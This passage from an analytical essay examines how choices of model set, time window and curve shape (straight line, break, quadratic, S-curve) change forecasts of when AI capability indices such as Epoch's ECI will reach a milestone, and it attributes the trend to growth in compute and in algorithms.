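A curve that converts index points into revenue leaves out several factors. Revenue depends on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of training new models, and on the margin it earns from those customers. Even with both held constant, revenue might not rise exponentially with the index. Competition could also force prices down as models improve, which would weaken the link between capability and revenue.

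To forecast a date, a forecaster still has to decide how much revenue the milestone requires. The AI Futures Project's milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group acknowledges that its revenue figure for this milestone is a guess. On the tenfold-per-15-points curve, a guess that is too high by a factor of two delays the forecast date by almost four months, and a factor of ten delays it by more than a year.

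No revenue figure can define AGI, because the same system can earn very different amounts. A company might keep its strongest model for its own research and earn nothing from it directly, while another might earn a lot from a narrow product that hundreds of millions of people use. Revenue can confirm that buyers value AI, and a sudden stall would be a warning sign for forecasts based on the index, but revenue doesn't show which tasks the system can do.

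Time horizons have a similar weakness. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, because it finds that target easier to specify. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates the current uplift at 2 and the target at 20. He assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

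The group found it encouraging that uplift, revenue and time horizons led to similar dates for the Automated Coder. This agreement is weaker evidence because the same forecasters chose the revenue target, the horizon target and the uplift estimates. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

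## Choosing which models and which years to fit

Most of the dates so far use the slope of 14.2 points a year that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models in September 2026. Its line for other models rises 6.4 points a year, and at that rate an ECI of 200 would come more than two and a half years later.

### How Epoch sorted the models

Epoch AI classifies every model released up to 27 February 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-4.5, as non-reasoning, except for seven named models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. It classifies every later model as reasoning. This rule misclassifies a few models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which answers without a reasoning stage. This doesn't affect the line, because GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 when the record was already 144.6.

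Epoch kept only the models that beat all earlier ones in their group. That left 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The groups overlap in time by more than five months because companies kept releasing non-reasoning models after o1-mini. Five of the ten non-reasoning models came out during the overlap, and none of those five was the best model available at its release. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scored 135.2 in December 2024, three months after o1-mini had scored 136.6.

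The slope of 6.4 therefore describes non-reasoning models more than it describes the frontier. The five non-reasoning models that led the field, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, improved by only 2.3 points a year, because nothing beat GPT-4 for almost a year. This slope depends heavily on GPT-4's score. If the true score were 120.8, the bottom of Epoch's interval, instead of 126.2, the slope would be 6.9.

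Adding one weak model has a similar effect. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 109.7 and was the best model in Epoch's table for 18 days in early 2023, but only because the table starts that January. Epoch left LLaMA-65B out of the fit because it considers GPT-4 the first true frontier model in the data. Including LLaMA-65B raises the slope of the early leaders from 2.3 to 9.3 points a year.

An earlier Epoch analysis went back to December 2021. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives slopes of about 8 points a year before that month and 15 after it, with a warning that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The two analyses nearly agree about recent progress, since slopes of 15 and 14.2 give dates for reaching an ECI of 200 that are about six weeks apart. They disagree more about the older pace,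 where slopes of 8 and 6.4 give dates a year apart.

### The date for 200 under five fits

Every row below starts from the same level, 168.8 on 3 December 2026, so the dates differ only because of the slope. The first two slopes are Epoch's, and the other three come from least-squares lines through the record-holders in Epoch's published table, which ends in summer 2026.

| Models on the line | Number | Points a year | Date for 200 |
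|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, September 2024 to June 2026 | 13 | 14.2 | February 2029 |
| Non-reasoning, March 2023 to February 2025 | 10 | 6.4 | October 2031 |
| All record-holders since GPT-4 | 18 | 13.6 | March 2029 |
| Record-holders in the last 12 months of data | 9 | 15.8 | November 2028 |
| Record-holders in the last 6 months of data | 5 | 16.7 | October 2028 |

The third row has almost the same slope as the one for reasoning models, even though it includes the slow period of 2023 and early 2024. This is because the best score jumped by nearly 13 points in the six months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and a single line spreads that jump over more than three years. The line fits the early models badly, passing 9 points below GPT-4 and 4 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Removing GPT-4 raises the slope to 15.8 and moves the date from March 2029 to November 2028.

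Using the second row as a forecast assumes that the gains from reasoning have run out and that progress will return to the pace of the older models. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* sees a similar pattern in METR's 80% horizons: stagnation after GPT-4, fast growth while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. Epoch's index shows no such return. Its record-holders from o3 onwards rise by 14.6 points a year, slightly faster than the reasoning models as a whole.

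### Starting from a model's score

Each fitted line also has its own current level. The 12-month line is at 170.2 in December 2026, and starting the forecast from that level moves its date from November 2028 to October 2028.

A forecast that starts from the newest model's measured score also depends on how far that model is from the trend. GPT-5 Pro was 2.2 points below Epoch's line when OpenAI released it in October 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above it in April 2026. With the same slope, one forecast from each model would give dates about three months apart.

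The effect is larger for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, lists the model's score as 174, about six points above the September trend line. A forecast that starts from that score and rises 14.2 points a year reaches 200 in September 2028, five months before the baseline date.

Some of those six points may come from a refit of the index, since Globaia's chart has GPT-4 at 122, four points lower than in Epoch's September table. If so, the September 2028 date mixes two versions of the index.

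### The best model or the top three

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab fitted its line to the three best models at each point in time, which reduces the influence of any one overrated model. Using the top three instead of only the best model hardly changes the forecast date on Epoch's scores. The average of the top three was 1.8 points below the best model when GPT-5 came out and 1.5 points below it when Claude Fable 5 did. Both series therefore rise at about the same rate, and the average reaches a given score a month or two later.

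The top three models can also come from the same company, in which case they are not independent results. In late April 2026, OpenAI held the top three places with GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro. A forecast of when several companies will have an ability should count only each company's best model and track the third-best of those.

Companies can also make progress look faster by releasing models more often. Suppose one company releases a small upgrade every month and another saves its improvements for a yearly release. On a chart of the best score to date, the second company appears to make no progress for most of the year. If the whole industry switches from yearly to monthly releases, improvements appear on the chart sooner after companies make them, so the line is temporarily steeper.

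Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with this by preparing the data in four ways:

- record-holders at release, each counted once;
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants;
- the best score available on each day;
- daily scores that rise in a straight line from one record to the next.

The last method removes the effect of release frequency, and Epoch AI found that its main conclusions held under all four methods. Release frequency could also affect the September 2026 fit, because seven of its 13 models came out in the last eight months of a 21-month period and each model counts equally. Interpolating between the same records day by day lowers the slope only slightly, to 13.9 points a year, and moves the date by about two weeks.

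### "Pro" versions and reasoning effort

Five of the 13 models in Epoch's fit are OpenAI "Pro" versions, which use more computing power for each answer than the ordinary versions. The Pro version scored 0.3 points higher than the ordinary one for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. This growing gap raises the slope of the fit. Without the Pro versions, the record-holders improve by 13.2 points a year and the projected date for reaching 200 moves to April 2029.

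Including OpenAI's Pro models makes sense when forecasting what AI can do at any price. The ordinary versions are a better guide to what most users will have, because part of the growth in the Pro scores may come from OpenAI using more computing power per answer.

The same problem arises with effort settings, which control how long a model reasons. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that the index now uses each model's strongest result across all settings. This rule is consistent, but it favours models that offer very expensive settings. Giving one model two names can also cause double counting. As Zvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's two new models are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so they should count as one.

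### One company or all of them

Among reasoning models in Epoch's table, OpenAI's record scores rise by 14.1 points a year and Anthropic's by 15.5. A forecast for a single company should use a line fitted to that company's models. That line can be too steep for forecasting the field as a whole, because a company that is catching up improves faster than the frontier.

The choice of models affected the result of METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia gives the two slopes as about 15 and 29 points a year and reports that the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

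METR says the lower ratio is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the field in 2025, but too low if the other companies' earlier models were more closely tuned to the benchmarks. Epoch's public scores give some support to the first possibility. In late September 2025, Anthropic's best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 3.1 points behind GPT-5. By June 2026, Anthropic's best score had risen 15.6 points to take the record, while the overall best score had risen 12.5, so about a fifth of Anthropic's gain came from catching up.

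The 29 points a year can't be used directly in the date formula, because the AECI uses different benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of how the two indices differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's index has more coding and multi-step tasks, and that mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's.

The ratios are easier to transfer. Epoch's record-holders improved by 14.0 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5. At 1.4 times that rate, the top score would reach 200 in mid-2028, and at 1.9 times, in early 2028. The 1.4 ratio is the better choice because the milestone is about the best model from any company.

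A ratio also depends on its baseline period. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's benchmark progress in the past year matched that of the previous two years combined. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 20 points a year instead of 15, the same 29 points would give a ratio of 1.45.

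### Release date or the date a company starts using a model

Companies use their models internally before releasing them. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training in August or September 2026 a model that METR's report calls Model 3. Zvi writes that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is a variant of Model 3. By then Anthropic had also finished training Model 4, in September or October.

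A constant delay of two or three months between training and release makes the internal date earlier by the same amount and doesn't change the slope. A changing delay is a bigger problem because it also affects the slope. If the delay grows from one month to three over a year, two models released 12 months apart finished training only 10 months apart. A measured slope of 14.2 points a year would then correspond to 17 points a year inside the company.

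Including internal models can also change the apparent pace. Anthropic estimated its acceleration at 1.7 times in the document it published with Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that someone who saw only the public models could still believe that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

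The internal date is right for forecasting when an ability first exists or starts to affect AI research, and the release date is right for forecasting its effects on everyone else. Most forecasters have to use release dates because companies rarely publish scores for unreleased models. Such scores would also be hard to check. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

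### How many models a short window leaves

A short window describes current conditions but contains few models. The usual standard error of the slope, which reflects how far the models scatter around their line, is 0.6 points a year for Epoch's 13 reasoning models, 1.1 for the nine in the last 12 months of data and 2.3 for the five in the last six months. With only five models, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about 9 to 24 points a year. That puts the date the index reaches 200 anywhere from March 2028 to early 2030, so the six-month line can't show whether progress has sped up, slowed down or continued at the same pace.

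The six-month slope is more sensitive to the newest model than the slope for all reasoning models. Leaving out Claude Fable 5 changes the slope for all reasoning models from 14.2 to 14.0 and moves the forecast date by about ten days. It changes the six-month slope from 16.7 to 18.6, which moves the date by two months.

Very short windows can exaggerate even a real change. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay about Claude Mythos Preview, claims that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months, or at least three times the usual pace, and asks whether a faster trend had begun. METR later used a year of models and found an increase of 1.9 times. The essay was right that progress had sped up, but two months were too short to measure by how much.

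Long windows fail differently, because they average in conditions that no longer hold. Ho and colleagues tested how a forecast made at the start of September 2024, days before OpenAI released o1-mini, would have performed. They chose that date deliberately and call it in some sense "maximally pessimistic". The forecast slightly underestimated the following year's models, and every model that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model. The size of the error in such a forecast depends on which early models are included. In Epoch's September 2026 table, a line through the five leaders from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicts a best score of 131 for August 2025, and adding LLaMA-65B raises the prediction to 140. Both are below GPT-5's score of 150.

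For a target two or three years away, the period since September 2024 seems the best default. It has enough models for a stable slope, and it starts with a known change in how companies train models, so the choice of start date doesn't depend on the scores. The 12-month line is a useful second estimate. The case for switching to it will be stronger if models released after June 2026 stay above the longer trend, but deciding whether the pace has changed requires a statistical test.

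### Reporting several windows and spotting a convenient one

A forecaster should choose the main window before calculating the date, explain the choice, and report results for at least one shorter and one longer window, with the number of models in each. For the illustrative target, the result could read: "At the pace of reasoning models since September 2024 (13 models), the trend reaches 200 in February 2029. The last 12 months of data (9 models) give November 2028, and a return to the pace of non-reasoning models would give October 2031."

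Averaging those dates would be a mistake. The average, late 2029, matches none of the three assumptions, and using it implies that a return to the old pace is as likely as the present pace continuing. A forecaster who wants a single date should say how probable each pace is.

Readers can check a published window by moving its start one model earlier and one model later. Each line below uses a window that ends with Claude Fable 5, and all the lines start from the same December 2026 level.

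| First model on the line | Number of models | Points a year | Date for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro (June 2025) | 9 | 15.8 | November 2028 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 | 16.7 | October 2028 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 7 | 18.3 | August 2028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 6 | 17.4 | September 2028 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 5 | 16.7 | October 2028 |

Someone who wanted to show rapid progress would start with GPT-5 Pro, because it was well below the trend and starting there makes the slope steeper. METR's comparison starts in the same month, which calls for some caution, though its result also depends on internal models that aren't in this table. All five slopes are above 14.2, so the hint of faster progress doesn't depend on starting in October, but the size of the increase does.

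A window that ends right after an unusually strong model deserves the same suspicion. A line from GPT-5's score of 150 to the 174 that Globaia reports for Claude Fable 5.2 rises 19 points a year. That line, based on only two models, would reach 200 in March 2028, almost a year before the baseline date.

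## Deciding between a straight line, a break and a curve

Nearly every date so far is based on the assumption that the index will keep rising in a straight line. The line is fitted to the models in the chosen window, but other shapes can fit the same models and diverge from the line afterwards. In the formulas below, *y* is the best score at time *t*, where *t* is in years.

- Straight line: $y=a+bt$. The slope *b* never changes.
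- Two lines with a break: $y=a+b_1t+(b_2-b_1)\max(0,\,t-\tau)$. The slope changes once, from $b_1$ to $b_2$, at the date $\tau$.
- Accelerating curve: $y=a+bt+ct^2$. The slope itself rises by 2*c* points a year, every year.
- S-curve: $y=L+(U-L)\,\sigma(k(t-t_0))$. The score climbs from a floor *L* towards a ceiling *U*. It rises fastest at the inflection point $t_0$, halfway between the two, and *k* sets how sharp the S is.

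Every shape in the table starts on 3 December 2026 with the trend line's level of 168.8 and slope of 14.2 points a year. The other parameters are illustrative, except the curve's 2.6, which comes from a fit described below. Both S-curves have their inflection point in December 2026.

| Shape | After December 2026 | Date for 200 | Date for 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 14.2 points a year throughout | February 2029 | August 2032 |
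| Break | 14.2 until December 2027, then 28.4 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Accelerating curve | 14.2 at first, rising by 2.6 every year | October 2028 | January 2031 |
| S-curve, ceiling 220 | 14.2 at first, then falling | June 2029 | never |
| S-curve, ceiling 190 | 14.2 at first, then falling | never | never |

An S-curve with a ceiling of 220 delays the illustrative milestone of 200 by only four months, even though growth starts to slow immediately. So "progress will level off eventually" is a weak objection to a forecast date for that milestone. The objection matters if the ceiling is near or below 200, so anyone who raises it should estimate the ceiling.

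### The same data can be linear and exponential

People who call AI progress linear and people who call it exponential are often describing the same models. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion formula, a year's gain of 14.2 index points multiplies the time horizon by about nine. A model at GPT-5's score of 150 has a horizon of 3 hours, one at 164.2 has 27 hours, and one at 178.4 has 246 hours. The first 14.2-point gain therefore adds 24 hours to the horizon, and the second adds 219.

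A straight line in the ECI therefore means exponential growth in the horizon, with a constant doubling time. A break in the line means the doubling time changed once. If the line curves upwards, the doubling time keeps shrinking, which forecasters call superexponential growth. A horizon that grew by a fixed number of hours a year would look like a slowdown on the index, because going from 3 hours to 6 adds 4.5 ECI points but going from 6 to 9 adds only 2.6.

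The shape of a trend can depend on how capability is measured, so a claim about shape needs to specify the measure. METR uses a fixed 50% success rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead compares models with the reliability that people achieve on tasks of the same length, and finds stronger support for superexponential growth on that measure.

### Epoch's break in April 2024

Epoch AI tested the index for a break using the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and November 2025. For each of 5,000 possible break dates, it fitted two lines that had to meet at that date. The errors were smallest with a break on 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

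Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the comparison has to penalize the extra parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both do this, and lower values are better. The break had an AIC of 43.6, against 48.8 for a single line, and it also had the lower BIC. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the break had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%. The date of the break and the size of the speed-up are less certain than the break's existence. Epoch's 90% intervals run from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up.

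Epoch left fitting a smooth curve for later work, so the table includes a quadratic curve fitted to the same 17 scores. Because the data end in November 2025, the table also shows what each shape would have predicted for 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set the record with a score of 162.5.

| Shape | Points a year | AIC | Predicted for June 2026 | Date for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 10.9 | 48.8 | 156.9 | May 2030 |
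| Two lines with a break | 8.3, then 15.5 | 43.6 | 162.9 | November 2028 |
| Quadratic curve | 6.0 in December 2021, rising by 2.6 every year | 46.1 | 163.4 | April 2028 |

The straight line missed the real score by more than five points, while the break and the curve came within a point of it, although the comparison is approximate because Epoch has since refitted the index. The break has a better AIC than the curve, but the gap of 2.5 makes it only about three times as well supported, and the search through 5,000 dates gave it an advantage that the AIC doesn't fully correct for. The data rule out one steady pace since 2021 fairly convincingly, but they don't show whether the pace changed once or has been changing all along. The dates forecast by the break and the curve are seven months apart for a score of 200 and 22 months apart for a score of 250.

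### Eight shapes and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI returned to the question in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* with more candidates and more measures. The four measures were:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index built from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, the second version of the machine-learning test used as an example earlier.

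Epoch fitted eight shapes to each measure. Three used straight lines: a single line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line with one break if the data supported one. The other five were curves that accelerate at different rates. The fastest was a hyperbola, $y=a+b/(t_0-t)$, which goes to infinity at the date $t_0$. None was an S-curve, and Epoch constrained the curves so that they could not slow down. The report therefore tests acceleration against a steady pace, and provides little evidence about whether progress is about to level off.

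Epoch judged the shapes by how well they predicted models not used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each shape to the models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later ones. It then added the next model, fitted the shapes again, and repeated this to the end of the data. The main criterion was the error over the six months after the last model in each fit. Epoch also dropped observations to check whether a different shape came out best.

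The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the three measures. The reasoning line started higher and rose roughly two to three times as fast. But several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

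WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line predicting best. In this test, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies haven't concentrated their recent training on such conditions, but also notes that the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train on the result. Forecasters have less reason to use the faster slope when a milestone involves work that is harder to check.

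The six-month criterion is sensible given how few years of data exist, but it is a weak guide to a forecast of more than two years. A shape can be better or worse by a fraction of a point at six months and still be far off at the milestone. For example, a quadratic curve fitted to the 13 reasoning models in Epoch's September table is 2 points above the straight line in December 2026, six months after the last model in the fit. By February 2029, when the line reaches 200, the curve is at 216.

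### One break or continuing acceleration

Epoch AI's two lines are not joined, so they separate a jump in the level from a change in the slope. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6 and the line for reasoning models was at 137.3. If some future method brought a second jump of 4.7 points without changing the slope, the forecast date for reaching 200 would move four months earlier, whether the jump happened next month or in 2028. A second doubling of the slope would bring the date forward by more the sooner it happened.

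In the strongest version of continuing acceleration, the slope has been growing steadily, and the April 2024 break is just one point in that growth. The slope grew by a factor of 1.85 between the middle of Epoch's first period and the middle of its second, almost exactly two years later, which is about 37% a year. If that growth had continued, the frontier would have risen by about 20 points a year in the 12 months to June 2026. The record-holders of those months rose by 15.8 points a year (95% interval roughly 13 to 18), close to the 15.5 Epoch measured after the break. This counts against acceleration as steep as 37% a year.

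The test doesn't rule out gentler acceleration. The quadratic curve fitted to the 13 reasoning models has a slope that rises by 2.6 points a year every year, the same as in the longer series, and it reaches 200 at the end of May 2028. The 95% interval for that 2.6 runs from −2.9 to +8.1. At the top of the interval, the curve reaches 200 in October 2027. At the bottom, it peaks at 185 in 2030 and never reaches 200. A forecaster who estimates the curvature from the recent data therefore learns almost nothing about the date. This is the best practical argument for a straight line, which isn't known to be right but has one fewer parameter to get wrong.

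The slope could also break downwards. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the growth of time horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies spend a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning and can't raise that share as fast. If the ECI went back to growing 8.3 points a year in December 2027, it would reach 200 in December 2029, ten months after the baseline date.

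The same problem affects forecasts made directly from time horizons. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's results with linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating trajectories, and all four fit equally well. The linear version gives a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for the date when the horizon reaches 125 years of human work, and the quadratic version gives July 2028 to March 2032.

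METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) accepts that there is a good argument that growth will eventually be superexponential, because a system that could do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon. But it warns that the AI Futures Project's forecasts are highly sensitive to exactly how superexponential the growth will be, and that there is little data on this. Such an argument, or the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, can justify giving the curve some weight, but neither can determine the value of *c*.

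### An alarm for the next acceleration

A forecaster who uses a straight line needs to notice when it stops fitting. Ho and colleagues include a test for this in the Rosetta paper. The test fits two lines to the record-holders, estimates the break date from the data, and reports an acceleration if the second slope is at least twice the first.

On real data, the test found a break in April 2024, when the rate of improvement rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. These rates convert to about 8 and 16 ECI points a year, close to Epoch's figures, as expected given how much data the two analyses share. The speed-up was a factor of 1.95, too small to raise an alarm under the test's own rule.

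Ho and colleagues then tried the test on simulated models whose true pace of progress they had set. They gave these models scores on simulated benchmarks, estimated capabilities from the scores alone, and measured how long the test took to detect an acceleration. With moderate noise in the scores and every model speeding up, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. A fourfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a doubling.

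Ho and colleagues also ran simulations in which nothing accelerated, and the test gave a false alarm in an average of 38% of them. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and on how long the test had been running. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, and the test detects every real doubling. Of 100 such situations, 20 produce a true alarm and about 30 a false one, so an alarm raises the probability from 20% to only 40%. They therefore recommend using the test as a prompt for further investigation. They call the method ad hoc and suggest that techniques designed for data arriving over time would do better.

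An alarm alone therefore shouldn't move the milestone date. Doubling the slope in December 2026 would bring the forecast date for reaching 200 forward by 13 months, from February 2029 to January 2028, and a forecaster who did this after every alarm would quite often do so without cause.

### The case for an S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argued that the levelling off had already begun. The paper fitted an S-curve to METR's 50% horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. METR's original paper had also tried an S-curve but put the inflection point far in the future.

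The S-curve fits well when error is measured in minutes. Its typical error is about 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential. But METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. In minutes, overestimating GPT-4's horizon twofold is no worse than a 3% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The last few models therefore determine the S-curve's shape almost entirely, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two errors isn't fair.

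An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. Models released around June 2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the fitted curve has to level off at a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit, and Epoch AI's copy of METR's data lists it at 289 minutes, although the interval runs from 109 minutes to 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5 hours, was above the ceiling. The old exponential was also too low, since doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes would have given about three and a half hours by then.

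Ge and colleagues had a second and more interesting model, in which the horizon is a product of two technologies:

$$h=\gamma_1\cdot\text{base}\cdot(1+\gamma_2\cdot\text{reasoning})$$

"Base" is what a model can do without a reasoning stage, "reasoning" is what that stage adds, and the two γ values set how much each contributes. Each technology follows its own S-curve. The fit puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. This model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, when the model starts to level off while the exponential keeps growing.

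Ge and colleagues also proved that multiplying several staggered S-curves gives growth that looks exponential until the last technology passes its inflection point. This happens because an S-curve grows exponentially when it is far below its inflection point and hardly grows when it is far above it. With three technologies, all three contribute to the growth rate at first, then two, then one. On a scale like the ECI, which behaves like the logarithm of the horizon, the slope would fall step by step unless someone introduced a new technology. The forecast then depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning arrives in time, which they say curve-fitting can't determine. They present levelling off as a plausible alternative and accept that exponential growth may continue.

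### The reply, and how long a trend should last

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that every exponential ends, but seldom at the moment when somebody is analysing it ("sigmoid" is another word for S-curve). Its main example of calling a slowdown too early is the paper, because the next model released after the analysis landed far from the predicted curve. Its other examples are the United Nations' birth-rate projections, which repeatedly showed falling rates levelling off, and solar power forecasts, which almost every year showed growth stopping.

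These cases show that early calls happen, though not how often. They appear in the essay because the forecasters were wrong, and its chart of airspeed records shows growth that did stop, at about 3,500 km/h. Still, underestimates have been common in AI recently. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher writes that her software engineering predictions for the whole year, published on 14 January, already seemed much too conservative a month later.

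For people who don't know what drives a trend, the essay proposes Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which the median time a trend has left is the time it has lasted so far. The chance that a trend of age *T* lasts at least another *s* years is then

$$P=\frac{T}{T+s}$$

Based on about seven years of rapid AI progress, the essay gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two more. The straight line takes 2.2 years to reach 200, and the same calculation gives a 76% chance that the trend lasts that long.

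The Lindy's law estimate depends on which trend is used. As the essay words the rule, a trend's age is counted from the last time it changed shape, which on the ECI was in 2024. The reasoning trend began with o1-mini in September 2024 and was 2.2 years old in December 2026, which gives a 50% chance that it holds until the milestone. The other 50% includes a change to either a faster or a slower trend. Used this way, Lindy's law supports wide uncertainty about the date and gives little support to either side of the dispute.

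### What could tell the shapes apart in time

A forecaster can write down what each shape predicts and check it later. These are the predicted levels for the five cases in the first table.

| Shape | December 2027 | June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 183.0 | 190.1 |
| Break in December 2027 | 183.0 | 197.2 |
| Accelerating curve | 184.3 | 193.1 |
| S-curve, ceiling 220 | 182.7 | 189.0 |
| S-curve, ceiling 190 | 181.2 | 185.0 |

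After a full year, all five shapes are within about three points of one another. Even an S-curve that will never pass 190 is less than two points below a straight line that is heading for 200. Individual record-holders have typically been a little over one point away from Epoch's line, so no single release in 2027 could show which shape is right. Globaia reports a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is above every shape's level for late 2026 and hardly helps to choose between them.

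The slope gives an earlier signal than the level. In the 12 months to June 2028, the frontier would gain 14.2 points on the line, 16.8 on the curve and 9.3 on the S-curve with the lower ceiling. With releases at the recent rate, a year of data would give the slope a standard error of about one point, enough to distinguish 9.3 from 14.2 eight months before the line reaches 200. The S-curve with a ceiling of 220 would gain 13.1, too close to the line's gain to distinguish, but it also moves the date very little. A break would be obvious by June 2028, but that is only a month before the index would reach 200.

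A bend that began in 2024 should show up sooner. The standard error on the yearly change in slope is now 2.5 points, about as large as the estimated change. If new records keep coming at the same rate and with the same scatter, the standard error will fall to about 0.8 by the middle of 2027. A real rise in slope of 2.6 points every year would then be clear, and its absence would make the case for a straight line much stronger. Successive record-holders are often versions of the same model, so the true standard error will be somewhat larger.

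Better measures would help as much as more models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) analyses a series of time horizons that ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026. A few results on METR's new, longer tasks would show whether the doubling time is still shrinking. WeirdML V2 showed no break, so if its scores also began to rise faster, the acceleration would seem to extend beyond programming and mathematics. If they stayed on their old line while the ECI bent upwards, a forecaster should suspect that the bend is specific to the kinds of task companies train on, and be slower to apply it to a milestone that covers other work.

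## Checking whether the causes of the trend will last

A line fitted to index scores uses only scores and dates, so extending it to 2029 assumes that whatever has raised the scores will keep raising them at the same rate. Forecasters can test that assumption by identifying the causes and asking how long each can last. The two main causes are greater computing power ("compute"), which AI companies have used more of in successive generations of models, and better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same compute.

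### Splitting the slope between compute and algorithms

Ho and colleagues separate the two with a second equation:

$$C=k\log F+b$$

Here *C* is a model's capability on the Rosetta scale, *F* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and the logarithm is natural. The constant *k* sets how much capability rises with compute, and *b* stands for everything else that makes a model better, which the paper treats as the quality of its algorithms.

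To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within the same family. One company had trained each family with a single recipe, so *b* should be the same for every model in it. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168. Using this average, they calculated each model's *b* from its score and training compute, and found that *b* rose by 0.297 units a year among frontier models.

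The frontier as a whole rose by 0.55 units a year. If *g* is the yearly increase in log *F*, then

$$0.55=0.168\,g+0.297,\qquad g=\frac{0.55-0.297}{0.168}=1.51$$

Algorithms therefore account for 0.297 units a year, or 54% of the slope, and compute for the other 0.253. Log *F* rose by 1.51 a year, which means that training compute grew by a factor of $e^{1.51}$, or about 4.5, every year. This matches Epoch AI's long-standing estimate of four to five times a year, but the match mostly confirms the arithmetic, because the estimate of *b* already used data on training compute.

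On the same figures, doubling a model's training compute adds 0.116 units, or 2.8 ECI points. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a sixth each year.

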